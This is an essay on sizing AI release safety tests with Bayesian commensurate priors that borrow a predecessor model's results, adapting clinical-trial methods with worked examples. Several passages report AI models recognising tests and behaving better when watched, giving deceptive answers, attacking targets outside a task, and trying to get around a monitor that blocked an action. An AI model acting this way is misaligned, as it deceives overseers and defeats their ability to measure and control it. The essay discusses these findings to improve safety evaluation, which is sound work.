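# Sizing a safety evaluation of a new AI model with results from earlier models: commensurate priors and their limits

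## What a release test measures and what it means to borrow from earlier models

A release test is a safety evaluation whose result decides whether a developer may release a new AI model. It consists of many independent trials, or items. An item may be a single prompt that asks for something dangerous, or a long task in which the model acts as an agent with tools and files. On each item the model either behaves acceptably or misbehaves. The failure rate is the share of items on which it misbehaves. Before the test, someone has to set a limit, which is the highest failure rate at which release is acceptable.

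A release test counts failures in a finite sample, and the true failure rate may be some way above or below the observed one. Adding items reduces this uncertainty but takes time and money. An agent task can run for hours, and a person may have to read the transcript to judge what the model did. Small differences between models take a large sample to detect. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated two models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on a set of 30 questions. Ranking the two correctly about 95% of the time took roughly 199 runs through the set, or nearly 6,000 answers per model.

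Developers have usually run the same test on an earlier model, the predecessor. Borrowing means counting the predecessor's results as evidence about the new model, so that the new test can be smaller. But if the new model is worse, the old results lower its estimated failure rate. This may lead to a false pass, in which a model passes the test even though its true failure rate is at or above the limit.

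The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same trade-off with medical devices, which also come in generations. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) accepts that results from earlier generations can sometimes predict the effects of the next one if the modifications are minor. The reason is that devices usually work physically and locally, so a small change tends to have a small effect. AI developers can't use this argument, because no physical mechanism keeps the effects of even a modest training change local, and they may change the training data, model size and safety training all at once. They have to argue case by case that old results are relevant.

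### The running example

Suppose the predecessor failed 40 of 2,000 items, or 2%, and the limit for release is 4%. The developer wants to know how much those 2,000 results should count in evaluating a new model.

Bayesian statistics provides a way to combine earlier results with new data, and the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines its terms plainly. The prior is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the study. Here, that quantity is the new model's failure rate. The likelihood connects each possible failure rate to the data, for example by giving the chance of 15 failures in 500 items if the true rate is 3%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood to produce the posterior, the distribution after the study. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with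 95% probability under the posterior.

The arithmetic is easier on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a failure rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 2% becomes −3.89 and 4% becomes −3.18. A failure rate can't go below zero, but a bell curve centered on 2% can easily extend below it. Log-odds avoid this problem because they run from minus to plus infinity. Proportional changes also keep about the same size on this scale. Doubling from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, and doubling from 0.2% to 0.4% is a step of 0.70. Clinical statisticians use log-odds too, and *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* compares response rates on this scale. The normal approximation needs a reasonable number of failures. Zheng, Jaki and Wason (2022), in *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage preexperimental data*, assume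 that the rate is not close to 0 or 1 before they treat log-odds ratios as normal. Forty failures are enough for a working approximation, but three are too few.

Precision is one divided by the variance. For n items and a failure rate p, the measured log-odds have a variance of about 1/(n × p(1 − p)), so each item adds about p(1 − p) to the precision. At a 2% failure rate, that is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 per item, which stays fixed in the calculations below. The predecessor's 2,000 items therefore give a precision of 39.2, which corresponds to a sampling variance s² of 0.0255. The 95% interval for the predecessor's failure rate runs from 1.5% to 2.7%.

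Precisions of independent evidence add up, for a reason that takes two lines. A normal prior with mean m₀ and precision P₀ is proportional to exp(−P₀(θ − m₀)²/2), where θ stands for the log-odds, and a normal likelihood around a measured value x with precision P₁ has the same form. Multiplying them adds the exponents, and the result is again normal, with

posterior precision = P₀ + P₁

posterior mean = (P₀m₀ + P₁x) / (P₀ + P₁).

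The posterior mean is an average of the old and the new result, with each one weighted by its precision.

Now let the new model fail 15 of 500 items, or 3%. If its true rate were still 2%, chance alone would produce 15 or more failures about one time in twelve, so the result is a little worrying but not damning. The 500 items carry a precision of 9.8. What the developer should conclude depends heavily on how much the predecessor's results count:

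| Weight given to the predecessor's 2,000 items | Estimated failure rate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the true rate is 4% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.5% | 18% |
| Worth 500 new items | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Full weight | 2.2% | 1.6% to 2.9% | about 5 in a million |

(With the information per item recalculated at 3%, the interval without borrowing would be 1.8% to 4.9%, which is just as undecided.)

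The same 15 failures are inconclusive in one row and nearly conclusive in another. The middle row uses a prior with a precision of 9.8. Dividing that by 0.0196 gives 500, so the prior is worth 500 new test items, called borrowed items for short.

Another reason to be suspicious of full weight is that it could let a developer release the new model without testing it, because the predecessor's interval ends at 2.7%, well under the limit. The FDA draft describes the same problem in trials of a drug for children. If the results from adults go into the prior without a discount, they may already meet the usual criteria for success, and they would often overwhelm whatever the trial in children found. The draft's remedy is a prior centred near the adult result with a wider spread.

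### Five attitudes to past data

How wide that spread should be, and why, depends on what one believes about the relation between the old parameter and the new one. Neuenschwander and colleagues (2010), in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*, worked on this problem for control groups, and Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights*, credit them with a list of five possible attitudes. Carried over to AI models, they are:

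- The old results are irrelevant, and the developer builds the prior without them (no borrowing).
- The models are exchangeable, meaning that their true log-odds all come from one common distribution, which a meta-analytic predictive prior estimates from the earlier models and uses to predict the next.
- The failure rates are equal but the old data deserve a discount, so a power prior raises the old likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 and each old item counts as a fraction of a new one.
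- The old result is a biased version of the new one, and a commensurate prior takes the predecessor's result as its centre, with a spread that expresses how far the two models may differ.
- The failure rates are simply equal, and the developer pools old and new items as if one model had taken them all.

The list comes from a longer classification with six types, which *Nonparametric Bayesian approach for dynamic borrowing of historical control data* (Ohigashi, Maruo and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 2004 book by Spiegelhalter and colleagues. The extra type is functional dependence, where a known formula predicts the new parameter from the old ones. Using it for a release test would require a trustworthy formula for predicting changes in failure rate from changes in training, and a developer who had one would need much less testing.

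Not borrowing is the safe default, but it requires more test items. Pooling is hard to defend for two different models, for the reason just given. Exchangeability is more attractive, but it is a stronger assumption than it seems. According to the FDA draft, outcomes are exchangeable if seeing the values without their labels would not help anyone guess which label goes with which value. Suppose a developer's last five models failed 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% of items, in that order. Anyone who knew that safety training had been improving could put the unlabelled figures in order of release, so the five are not exchangeable without a correction for the trend. Results from a single predecessor also can't show how much models vary.

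The power prior and the commensurate prior are harder to tell apart because they can give identical answers when there is only one predecessor. Raising the likelihood of the 2,000 old items to the power 0.25 makes them worth 500 new ones. The variance of a commensurate prior is the sampling variance plus the variance of the true change between models. This prior is also worth 500 new items if the standard deviation of that change, called the between-release standard deviation or τ, is about 0.28 in log-odds. An increase of 0.28 in log-odds multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.3.

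The power prior and the commensurate prior respond differently to the amount of old data. If the predecessor had taken 20,000 items, the same power prior would have been worth 5,000 new items, and the commensurate prior with the same τ would have been worth about 645. This seems to me the decisive argument for the commensurate prior in this setting, because testing the old model more thoroughly does not make the new model any more similar to it.

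*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) distinguishes commensurate priors, which model the similarity of the two parameters directly, from power priors, which discount the data.

The power prior is simple, works with almost any model, and is easy to explain to a release committee ("each old item counts as a quarter"). But the power is hard to choose because it doesn't correspond to anything that anyone can measure directly, whereas a developer can compare τ with the changes between past releases. Estimating the power from the data also has a drawback. Murray, Hobbs and Carlin (2015), in *Combining Nonexchangeable Functional or Survival Data Sources in Oncology*, note that a power prior with an unknown power tends to discount the old data too much, even when the old and new data are identical.

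The commensurate prior is centred on the predecessor's result, so it implicitly assumes that a change for the worse and a change for the better are equally likely. A developer who has removed a safety filter, or who knows that the new model is better at getting round restrictions, should not use that centre without adjusting it.

Clinical experience also suggests that the gain from borrowing will be modest. In one example from Neuenschwander and colleagues, 930 control patients from 11 earlier trials were worth about 90 new patients, even though the trials differed fairly little. In another, where the differences were moderate to substantial, 363 patients from four trials were worth about 20.

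### Where the method comes from

The statistical literature on borrowing usually starts with Pocock, who in 1976 proposed adding historical controls to the control group of a randomised trial and gave criteria for judging whether they were comparable. As Murray and colleagues describe it, Pocock's approach fixed the amount of variation between sources in advance, regardless of the new data. Hobbs and colleagues introduced commensurate priors in 2011. Their 2012 version puts some prior probability on the old and new parameters being practically equal and the rest on much looser agreement, and the new data then shift probability between the two. In *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho class commensurate priors as "potential bias" models and say that such models often take this form when there is only one historical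 source.

Zheng and colleagues turned the idea into a method for choosing a sample size. They replaced the earlier prior on the degree of agreement with one that allows the number of participants to be calculated from formulas. They also gave each past source a discrepancy weight w, from 0 to 1, which is the prior probability that its result is not relevant to the new experiment. Their worked example was based on a trial in polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammatory disease of the blood vessels. Patients with the disease are scarce, as are expensive agent tasks.

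Whitehead and colleagues showed that the amount borrowed did not fall evenly as the weight w rose. In an illustration with two sources, nearly all the borrowing had gone once w passed about 0.2, so an expert who answered "0.5" in good faith would have discarded almost everything. With several sources, a higher weight could even increase the amount borrowed. Whitehead and colleagues changed the way the sources combine and rescaled the weights so that the sample size changes evenly with w. The journal version, Whitehead and colleagues (2026), describes the rescaled weight as a percentage of information to borrow or discount, whereas the preprint called it a probability of relevance or irrelevance.

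Regulators have accepted borrowing in approval decisions. According to the FDA draft, the main analysis of the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally included data from a phase 2 trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022. No one appears to have published an AI release test whose size came from a commensurate prior. Applying the method to model releases therefore extends work on clinical trials, and the figures for the 2% predecessor are worked examples, not published findings.

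Two pieces of related work come closest. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) builds a weak prior for a new evaluation from public results for 301 models on other benchmarks. It borrows across tests, and its overall mean is a success rate of about 51%, which would help little with a failure rate near 2%.

Hariri and colleagues propose using an older version's results as a prior for a newer one, but for ranking models, not for a pass-or-fail decision. They tested this on eight simulated models with 30 questions each, randomly perturbing every model to imitate an update, and repeated the simulation 50,000 times. The update changed the ranking in about 86% of cases. A few runs of old data per question helped while new results were scarce. With 16 old runs per question, the old data helped at first but hurt as new results came in, because it outweighed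 them. They left the question of how much old data to use in practice to future work.

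## Deciding which earlier results qualify

A commensurate prior allows for a difference between two models, but not for a change in the test. If the developer has also replaced the grader or rewritten the prompts, the predecessor's 2% measures something else. Widening the prior is a poor fix because nobody knows how much wider it should be. So before using any formula, the developer has to check whether the old results came from the same test.

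### Pocock's conditions, adapted to models

*Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) lists Pocock's six criteria for historical controls in full. The left column of the table paraphrases the criteria, and the right column adapts them to release tests.

| Pocock's condition for old control patients | Check for a release test |
|---|---|
| They had a precisely defined treatment, the same as the new controls | The models are of a comparable type, with the same tools, system prompt and safety filters around them |
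| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | The items are the same, or come from the same source under the same selection rules |
| The investigators judged the outcome by the same methods | The same grader, with the same instructions, decides what counts as a failure |
| Their important characteristics had a similar distribution | The mix of topics, languages and difficulty is the same |
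| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same team or software ran the test, with the same sampling settings (reasoning effort, randomness, attempts per item) |
| Nothing else suggests that the results should differ | The developer knows of no other reason to expect a difference |

The first condition can't be applied literally, because the control treatment stays fixed in a trial but the model changes in a release test, so a strict reading would disqualify every predecessor. FDA reviewers sometimes cite Pocock's conditions, but Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, point out that the conditions were meant for historical controls added to a concurrent randomised group and may not all apply elsewhere. The natural adaptation for a release test is to let the model differ and keep everything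 else the same.

Old clinical data only occasionally meet Pocock's conditions exactly, so Hatswell and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing criteria with a table of ten questions that help a team describe the differences and choose a statistical adjustment. That tolerance makes sense in medicine because nobody can treat the patients of ten years ago again under today's protocol. A developer can usually rerun an old model under today's conditions, so a mismatch in "everything else" is harder to justify.

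Small differences in set-up can change results substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of a model released that September, includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and looked for attacks on targets outside the task. In one comparison, it found such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a different set of simulated office tasks, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unwanted outcomes 18.8% of the time, but 8.0% when its prompt included a policy on when to ask the user for approval.

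Sampling settings matter because they change the measured failure rate. If a model fails 2% of single attempts, and an item counts as failed when any of 15 independent attempts fails, the model will fail about 26% of the items.

The grader is often another AI model, and it makes mistakes. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's factuality grader agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers. The measured rate is then 2.3%. A new grader that catches the same share of failures but wrongly flags 1.5% of acceptable answers would measure 3.3% on the same answers. A developer who has kept the transcripts can easily fix this by running the current grader over all 2,000 of them, without running the predecessor again.

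OpenAI matched models by type, comparing its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with an earlier reasoning model, o3, and the faster gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. On one set of prompts about non-violent crime, designed to get round the models' refusals, gpt-5-main failed 6.6% of the time, GPT-4o 6.3% and o3 1.5%. Using o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-main, perhaps because o3 was the more advanced model, would have given a starting estimate less than a quarter of gpt-5-main's actual rate.

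The developer should write these rules down before looking at the old results. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* likewise recommends that clinical trials define the variables and inclusion criteria before searching the databases. Seeing the results first makes it tempting to pick the predecessor with the best score. Suppose five earlier models all had a true failure rate of 2.5% and each took 2,000 items. The lowest of the five observed rates would average about 2.1% by luck alone.

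### Faults peculiar to AI models

Developers study one model's failures to train the next. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training environments around situations where earlier reasoning models had been particularly deceptive, such as coding tasks with an impossible step, broken tools, and questions about a missing image. The rate of deceptive answers then fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for gpt-5-thinking in a coding test, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% with missing images. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share it correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The measures differ and AbstentionBench may be harder, but this pattern is what one would expect if training helps most on tests that resemble it.

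In the running example, suppose the predecessor's 40 failures came from 40 unusual requests, and the developer trains the new model until it handles all of them. A test on the same 2,000 items might now show no failures, but those items would be measuring whether the training fixed those 40 requests. If the training doesn't help with other unusual requests, 2,000 fresh items from the same source would still produce about 40 failures. Leaving out the predecessor's results doesn't solve this, because the new model's own results are distorted.

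Fresh items solve this problem if the developer writes them after training or keeps their source away from the training team. OpenAI did both for GPT-6 Astra. Half the jailbreak prompts (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help) in its fixed tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also wrote a new test after training to measure how often an agent tries to get around a second model that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none.

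Some items are also in the test because earlier models failed them. OpenAI built its production benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A predecessor's failure rate on such items is higher than its rate in ordinary use. The rate also partly reflects bad luck when the items were selected, so the predecessor would probably do somewhat better on a second run. Borrowing an inflated rate makes a false pass less likely, but makes any improvement in the new model look larger than it is.

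#### Test recognition

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Recognition can increase from one model to the next, which is a problem for borrowing earlier results. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, and found signs of test recognition in the written reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, such signs appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of those from the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

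The increase has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, a finding that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In an extreme case, this could mislead badly. Suppose that a model never misbehaves once it recognises a test, and that the old model recognises 2.8% of items and the new one 50.6% (the two figures come from different tests, so this is only an illustration). A predecessor with a measured failure rate of 2% would then fail about 2.1% of the time in ordinary use. A new model that fails 4% of the time in ordinary use would be at the limit for release, and its measured rate would also be about 2%.

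OpenAI's own comparison is more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on the coding tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 that GPT-5.6 Sol received. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had written about being tested, so those tasks do not explain the improvement. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and Mowshowitz believes that Astra already did.

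The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks no real person will suffer may behave worse than it would elsewhere. The AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks.

OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like tests that the model saw in training. Before borrowing earlier results, a developer should use the same method to measure how often each model recognizes that it is being tested. If the rates are far apart, the developer should not borrow the earlier results and should also doubt the new ones. Adding more items of the same kind will not improve the new results.

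#### Hosted models that change

Many models run on the developer's servers, and the developer can update them without changing their names. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warned that its comparison values for live models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the values at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update on 7 October to two models that OpenAI had added to the GPT-6 Astra card 15 days earlier.

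The test can change too. In the Astra card, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its new ones, because policies, graders and datasets evolve. It also corrected Astra's own scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publication, after finding a misconfiguration. A developer who wants to borrow from its results later should therefore store the exact model version, the test configuration and the transcripts, as well as the published percentage. Outside evaluators may not have access to the right predecessor at all. Apollo had to compare Astra's test recognition with GPT-5.5's because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

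### What institutions accept

The closest thing to an official rule for AI is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer must first have a safe reference model to compare it with, and that model has to meet three criteria:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
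- The developer has sufficient knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the code takes for granted if the developer made the model.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies for a particular type of risk if it meets three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different scenario for how the harm could come about.
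- Its scores on light-weight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk are all equal to or below those of the reference model. The code allows a negligible margin of error, and minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, points to a material increase in risk.

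The developer must also include a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it had skipped.

In return, the developer may do without independent external evaluators, both before release and in later monitoring, and need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of that report. The developer must still run its own evaluations, so the provision does not directly support a smaller release test. A leading developer's next flagship usually scores higher on capabilities, which rules it out, so the provision is likely to benefit mainly smaller or cheaper models. Equal capability is also weak evidence about misbehaviour. Two models with the same knowledge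 of biology can differ greatly in how often they refuse a dangerous request, and the developer would find that out from the release test.

OpenAI went further with gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses more computing power in parallel. It judged the existing safety results to be "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests in that setting. This amounts to pooling with no discount and no new items. Pooling is easier to justify here than for any two separately trained models, because the underlying model is the same, but the difference in sampling settings can matter. For example, a system might make four independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of failure, and return one of them. If it returned a bad answer whenever there was one, its failure rate would be 7.8%. If it did so only when all four were bad, the rate would be practically zero. A modest test of 200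 items in the new setting could have distinguished these cases, with about 16 failures expected in the first and none in the second.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* makes a weaker similarity claim, that the approach to safety mitigations for GPT-5.2 is largely the same as for GPT-5. Similar methods give some reason to expect similar failure rates, but they can't replace a measurement.

Older safety fields set different standards for how similar a new system must be to an earlier one before the earlier evidence counts. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency. It accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). US law is more flexible for many medical devices, which can reach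 the market if the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally sold. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

Salako and colleagues say one could reasonably call the IEC rule "too Draconian". They accept that after any change, past operation is no longer a sample from the process the assessor wants to predict. But they consider it only a little less relevant, and think discarding it does the most harm where the required reliability is so high that direct evidence is never enough. They find it difficult to quantify how much relevance is lost. The between-release standard deviation τ is one way to do so. They instead state a probability that the new system is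 no worse than the old one, and derive worst-case bounds from it.

The case for the rule is that a small change can radically reduce reliability. Salako and colleagues concede this but consider it rare, and they note that even bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a recent AI example. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external safety filters switched off, on requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in comparable tests, but this variant rarely did. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. With the production filters on, all variants refused throughout. A tester relying on GPT-6 Astra's good result might have missed the fault in the model itself.

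The IEC rule is too strict as a general principle because it would forbid borrowing results between any two models, but it is about right for the test conditions, which the developer can and should keep identical. The model may differ, provided it is still tested on enough new items to reveal a collapse like the one SecureBio found.

### Choosing what to do

If the test has changed, rerunning the predecessor on current items rarely saves work. With τ at 0.28, as in the earlier comparison with the power prior, running the predecessor on 500 current items produces a prior worth about 285 items run on the new model. The developer would learn more by giving those 500 items to the new model. Rerunning is worthwhile if the old model is much cheaper to run, or if evaluations of at least two new models will use the results. A small rerun can also check whether old results still hold. If nothing has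 changed, the predecessor should fail about 8 of 400 current items, and 16 or more failures would occur only about one time in a hundred.

With that in mind, the developer can choose as follows:

- Reuse the old results if the items, prompts, tools, filters and sampling settings are unchanged, the exact version of the predecessor is on record, and the current grader has scored the old transcripts. The new model must not have trained on the items or close variants of them, and both models should recognise the test about equally often.
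- Rerun the predecessor on current items if the test has changed or the old items have leaked into training, provided that the developer still has the right version and the rerun is worth its cost. If only the grader has changed, rescoring the transcripts is enough.
- Do not borrow if nobody can identify or run the version that produced the old results and the test has since changed, if the models are of different types, or if test recognition has risen sharply. The same applies if the developer has a specific reason to expect the new model to be worse and cannot put a figure on it.

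## Building the prior from one earlier model

Once the predecessor's results qualify, the developer has to turn them (40 failures in 2,000 items in the running example) into a prior for the new model. The variance of the commensurate prior is the sampling variance s², here 0.0255, plus the variance of the true change between models. The developer already knows s² but still has to determine the variance of the true change.

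Zheng and colleagues derived the prior for the difference between two treatment groups. A release test has only one group, but this changes little. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets up a commensurate prior for a single group's response rate, and Whitehead and colleagues give a sample-size formula for a single-arm trial with a yes-or-no outcome.

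### The derivation

Let θ_old be the predecessor's true log-odds of failure and θ_new the new model's. The starting assumption is

θ_new ~ N(θ_old, 1/ν),

which is a normal distribution centred on the old value with variance 1/ν. The symbol ν (nu) stands for the precision of the change from one model to the next. If ν is 25, the change has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the new odds of failure will probably (with 95% probability) be within a factor of 1.5 of the old odds. If ν is 1, that factor is about 7.

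A developer who knew ν could stop here. But results from one predecessor contain no information about ν, and even after the new test there is only one observed change to estimate it from. Murray and colleagues call estimating this precision inherently difficult. So ν needs a prior of its own, and Zheng and colleagues use a mixture of two gamma distributions:

ν ~ w·Gamma(a01, b01) + (1 − w)·Gamma(a02, b02).

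A gamma distribution with shape a and rate b covers the positive numbers and has mean a/b. The distribution with a01 and b01, called the wide part, gives more weight to small values of ν, which allow large changes between models. The distribution with a02 and b02, called the narrow part, gives more weight to large values of ν, which keep the new model close to the old one. The discrepancy weight w is the prior probability of the wide part.

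In their worked example, the wide part is Gamma(2, 2) and the narrow part is Gamma(18, 3). *Bayesian sample size determination using commensurate priors to leverage pre-experimental data* (Zheng, Jaki and Wason, 2020), the preprint of the same paper, reports that ν has a mean of 1 and a 95% interval from 0.12 to 2.79 in the wide part, and a mean of 6 and a 95% interval from 3.56 to 9.07 in the narrow part.

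Hobbs and colleagues used a "spike-and-slab" prior, in which the spike represents the case of practical equality. Replacing it with the gamma mixture makes the next step solvable by hand.

That step removes ν by averaging over all its possible values. Write d for the change θ_new − θ_old. For a given ν, the normal density of d is proportional to √ν·exp(−νd²/2), and the gamma density of ν is proportional to ν^(a−1)·exp(−bν). Their product is

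ν^(a−1/2)·exp(−ν(b + d²/2)),

which again has the form of a gamma density in ν, so its integral is a standard result. As a function of d, the integral is proportional to

(1 + d²/(2b))^−(a+1/2).

This is a t distribution with 2a degrees of freedom. A t distribution looks like a normal curve but has heavier tails, so values far from the centre are more probable. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. The narrow part has 36 degrees of freedom and is nearly normal, while the wide part has 4 and much heavier tails. Averaging over ν therefore gives a mixture of two t distributions, both centred on θ_old.

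A t distribution of this kind has variance b/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1. For the two parts, this gives

- wide part: 2/(2 − 1) = 2
- narrow part: 3/(18 − 1) = 0.176.

The variance of the wide part is 2 even though ν has a mean of 1, because an occasional very small ν produces a very large variance. This raises the average of 1/ν above one divided by the average of ν.

Zheng and colleagues then replace the mixture with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, a technique called moment matching. Because the two parts share a centre, the variance of the mixture is just the weighted average of their variances. This is the between-release variance:

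τ² = w·b01/(a01 − 1) + (1 − w)·b02/(a02 − 1).

The last step deals with θ_old, which the developer knows only through the measured value of −3.89 with sampling variance s². If the sampling error in the old test is independent of the true change between models, the two variances add up. The prior for the new model is then normal, with mean −3.89 and variance

ξ² = s² + w·b01/(a01 − 1) + (1 − w)·b02/(a02 − 1).

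Some of the printed formulas for the intermediate steps contain errors that would affect anyone programming them. Zheng and colleagues give b/a as the scale of each t distribution, but it is the square of the scale. Entering 0.167 as the scale of the narrow part, instead of 0.408, makes its variance one-sixth of the correct value. With w at 0, the prior would then be worth about 930 new items instead of 253. Their formula for the t mixture also omits the constant in front of each part, which is 0.375 for the wide part and 0.970 for the narrow one. Using the formula as printed turns a w of 20% into about 39%. Whitehead and colleagues give the variance of the measured log-odds in a single-arm trial as np(1 − p), which is the precision. None of these errors affects ξ² or the final sample-size formulas.

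### What the formula gives for the running example

With the components of Zheng and colleagues and the 2% predecessor, the formula gives the following priors.

| Discrepancy weight w | τ² | ξ² | 95% prior range for the new failure rate | Borrowed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.202 | 0.8% to 4.7% | 253 |
| 0.2 | 0.541 | 0.567 | 0.5% to 8.2% | 90 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.026 | 0.1% to 25% | 25 |

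Even if a developer is certain that the old results are relevant, the prior counts the 2,000 old items as only 253. Zheng and colleagues recommend choosing the two components to represent very limited borrowing and complete pooling, but Gamma(18, 3) is far from complete pooling here. The extra variance of 0.176 was moderate in their worked example, where the past sources had sampling variances between 0.22 and 0.36, but it is seven times the sampling variance for a predecessor with 2,000 items.

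They also found that replacing Gamma(18, 3) with Gamma(54, 3) made little difference in their examples. But in the running example with w at 0, the same replacement lowers τ² to 0.057 and raises the number of borrowed items from 253 to 621. For a hypothetical trial of exercise in Alzheimer's disease, Whitehead and colleagues used more extreme components, a narrow one with a variance of about one millionth and a wide one with a variance of 101. With these components, the number of borrowed items would fall from the full 2,000 at w = 0 to half an item at w = 1.

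The components have to suit both the size of the old test and the plausible changes between releases. A developer therefore can't copy them from a published trial and adjust only w. The section on setting the degree of similarity covers how to choose the components.

### Can the prior express uncertainty about similarity?

Suppose the developer thinks the new model is probably very like the old one, but sees a real chance that something in training has changed its behaviour a great deal. The gamma mixture can express this belief with a narrow part for the case where little has changed and a wide part, with probability w, for the case where much has. The new data then update the probability of the wide part. A result close to the old one lowers it, so the old data get more weight, while a result far from the old one raises it towards 1, so the old data get little.

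In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues say the gamma mixture overcomes prior-data conflict, which occurs when new data disagree with the prior. This is a fair description of the mixture, but their sample-size formula uses the single normal distribution, which does not have this property. Once moment matching has merged the two parts, w affects only the width of the prior, and new results cannot change w.

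A conjugate prior, such as a normal prior for normal data, always leads to a compromise between the prior and the data, while a heavy-tailed prior has almost no influence when the two conflict (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*). Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls heavy tails a natural way to resolve such conflicts, and adds that the heavy-tailed prior should give similar answers to the normal prior it replaces when there is no conflict.

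### A worked comparison

The loss is easier to see in a simplified mixture that replaces each gamma distribution with one fixed value, so that the prior is a mixture of two normal distributions. Murray and colleagues similarly rewrite their spike-and-slab prior as a narrow and a wide normal distribution with the same centre. *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two fixed precisions, 20 and 0.1, for clinical trials that add treatments while they are running.

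Suppose τ² is 0.04 with 80% probability and 2 with 20% probability. The sampling variance s² is still 0.0255. The new test has 600 items, each with a precision of 0.0196, so the total precision is 11.76 and the variance of the new measured log-odds is 1/11.76, or 0.085.

Suppose the new result is 0.2 above the old one in log-odds, a failure rate of 2.4%. If the narrow part is right, the difference between the two measured results has variance 0.04 + 0.0255 + 0.085 = 0.1505. If the wide part is right, the variance is 2 + 0.0255 + 0.085 = 2.1105. At a difference of 0.2, the two normal densities are 0.90 and 0.27. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for updating the weights, which is to multiply each part's prior probability by the density it assigned to the observed data and then rescale. Here the products are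 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.720 and 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054, so the probability of the narrow part rises from 80% to 93%.

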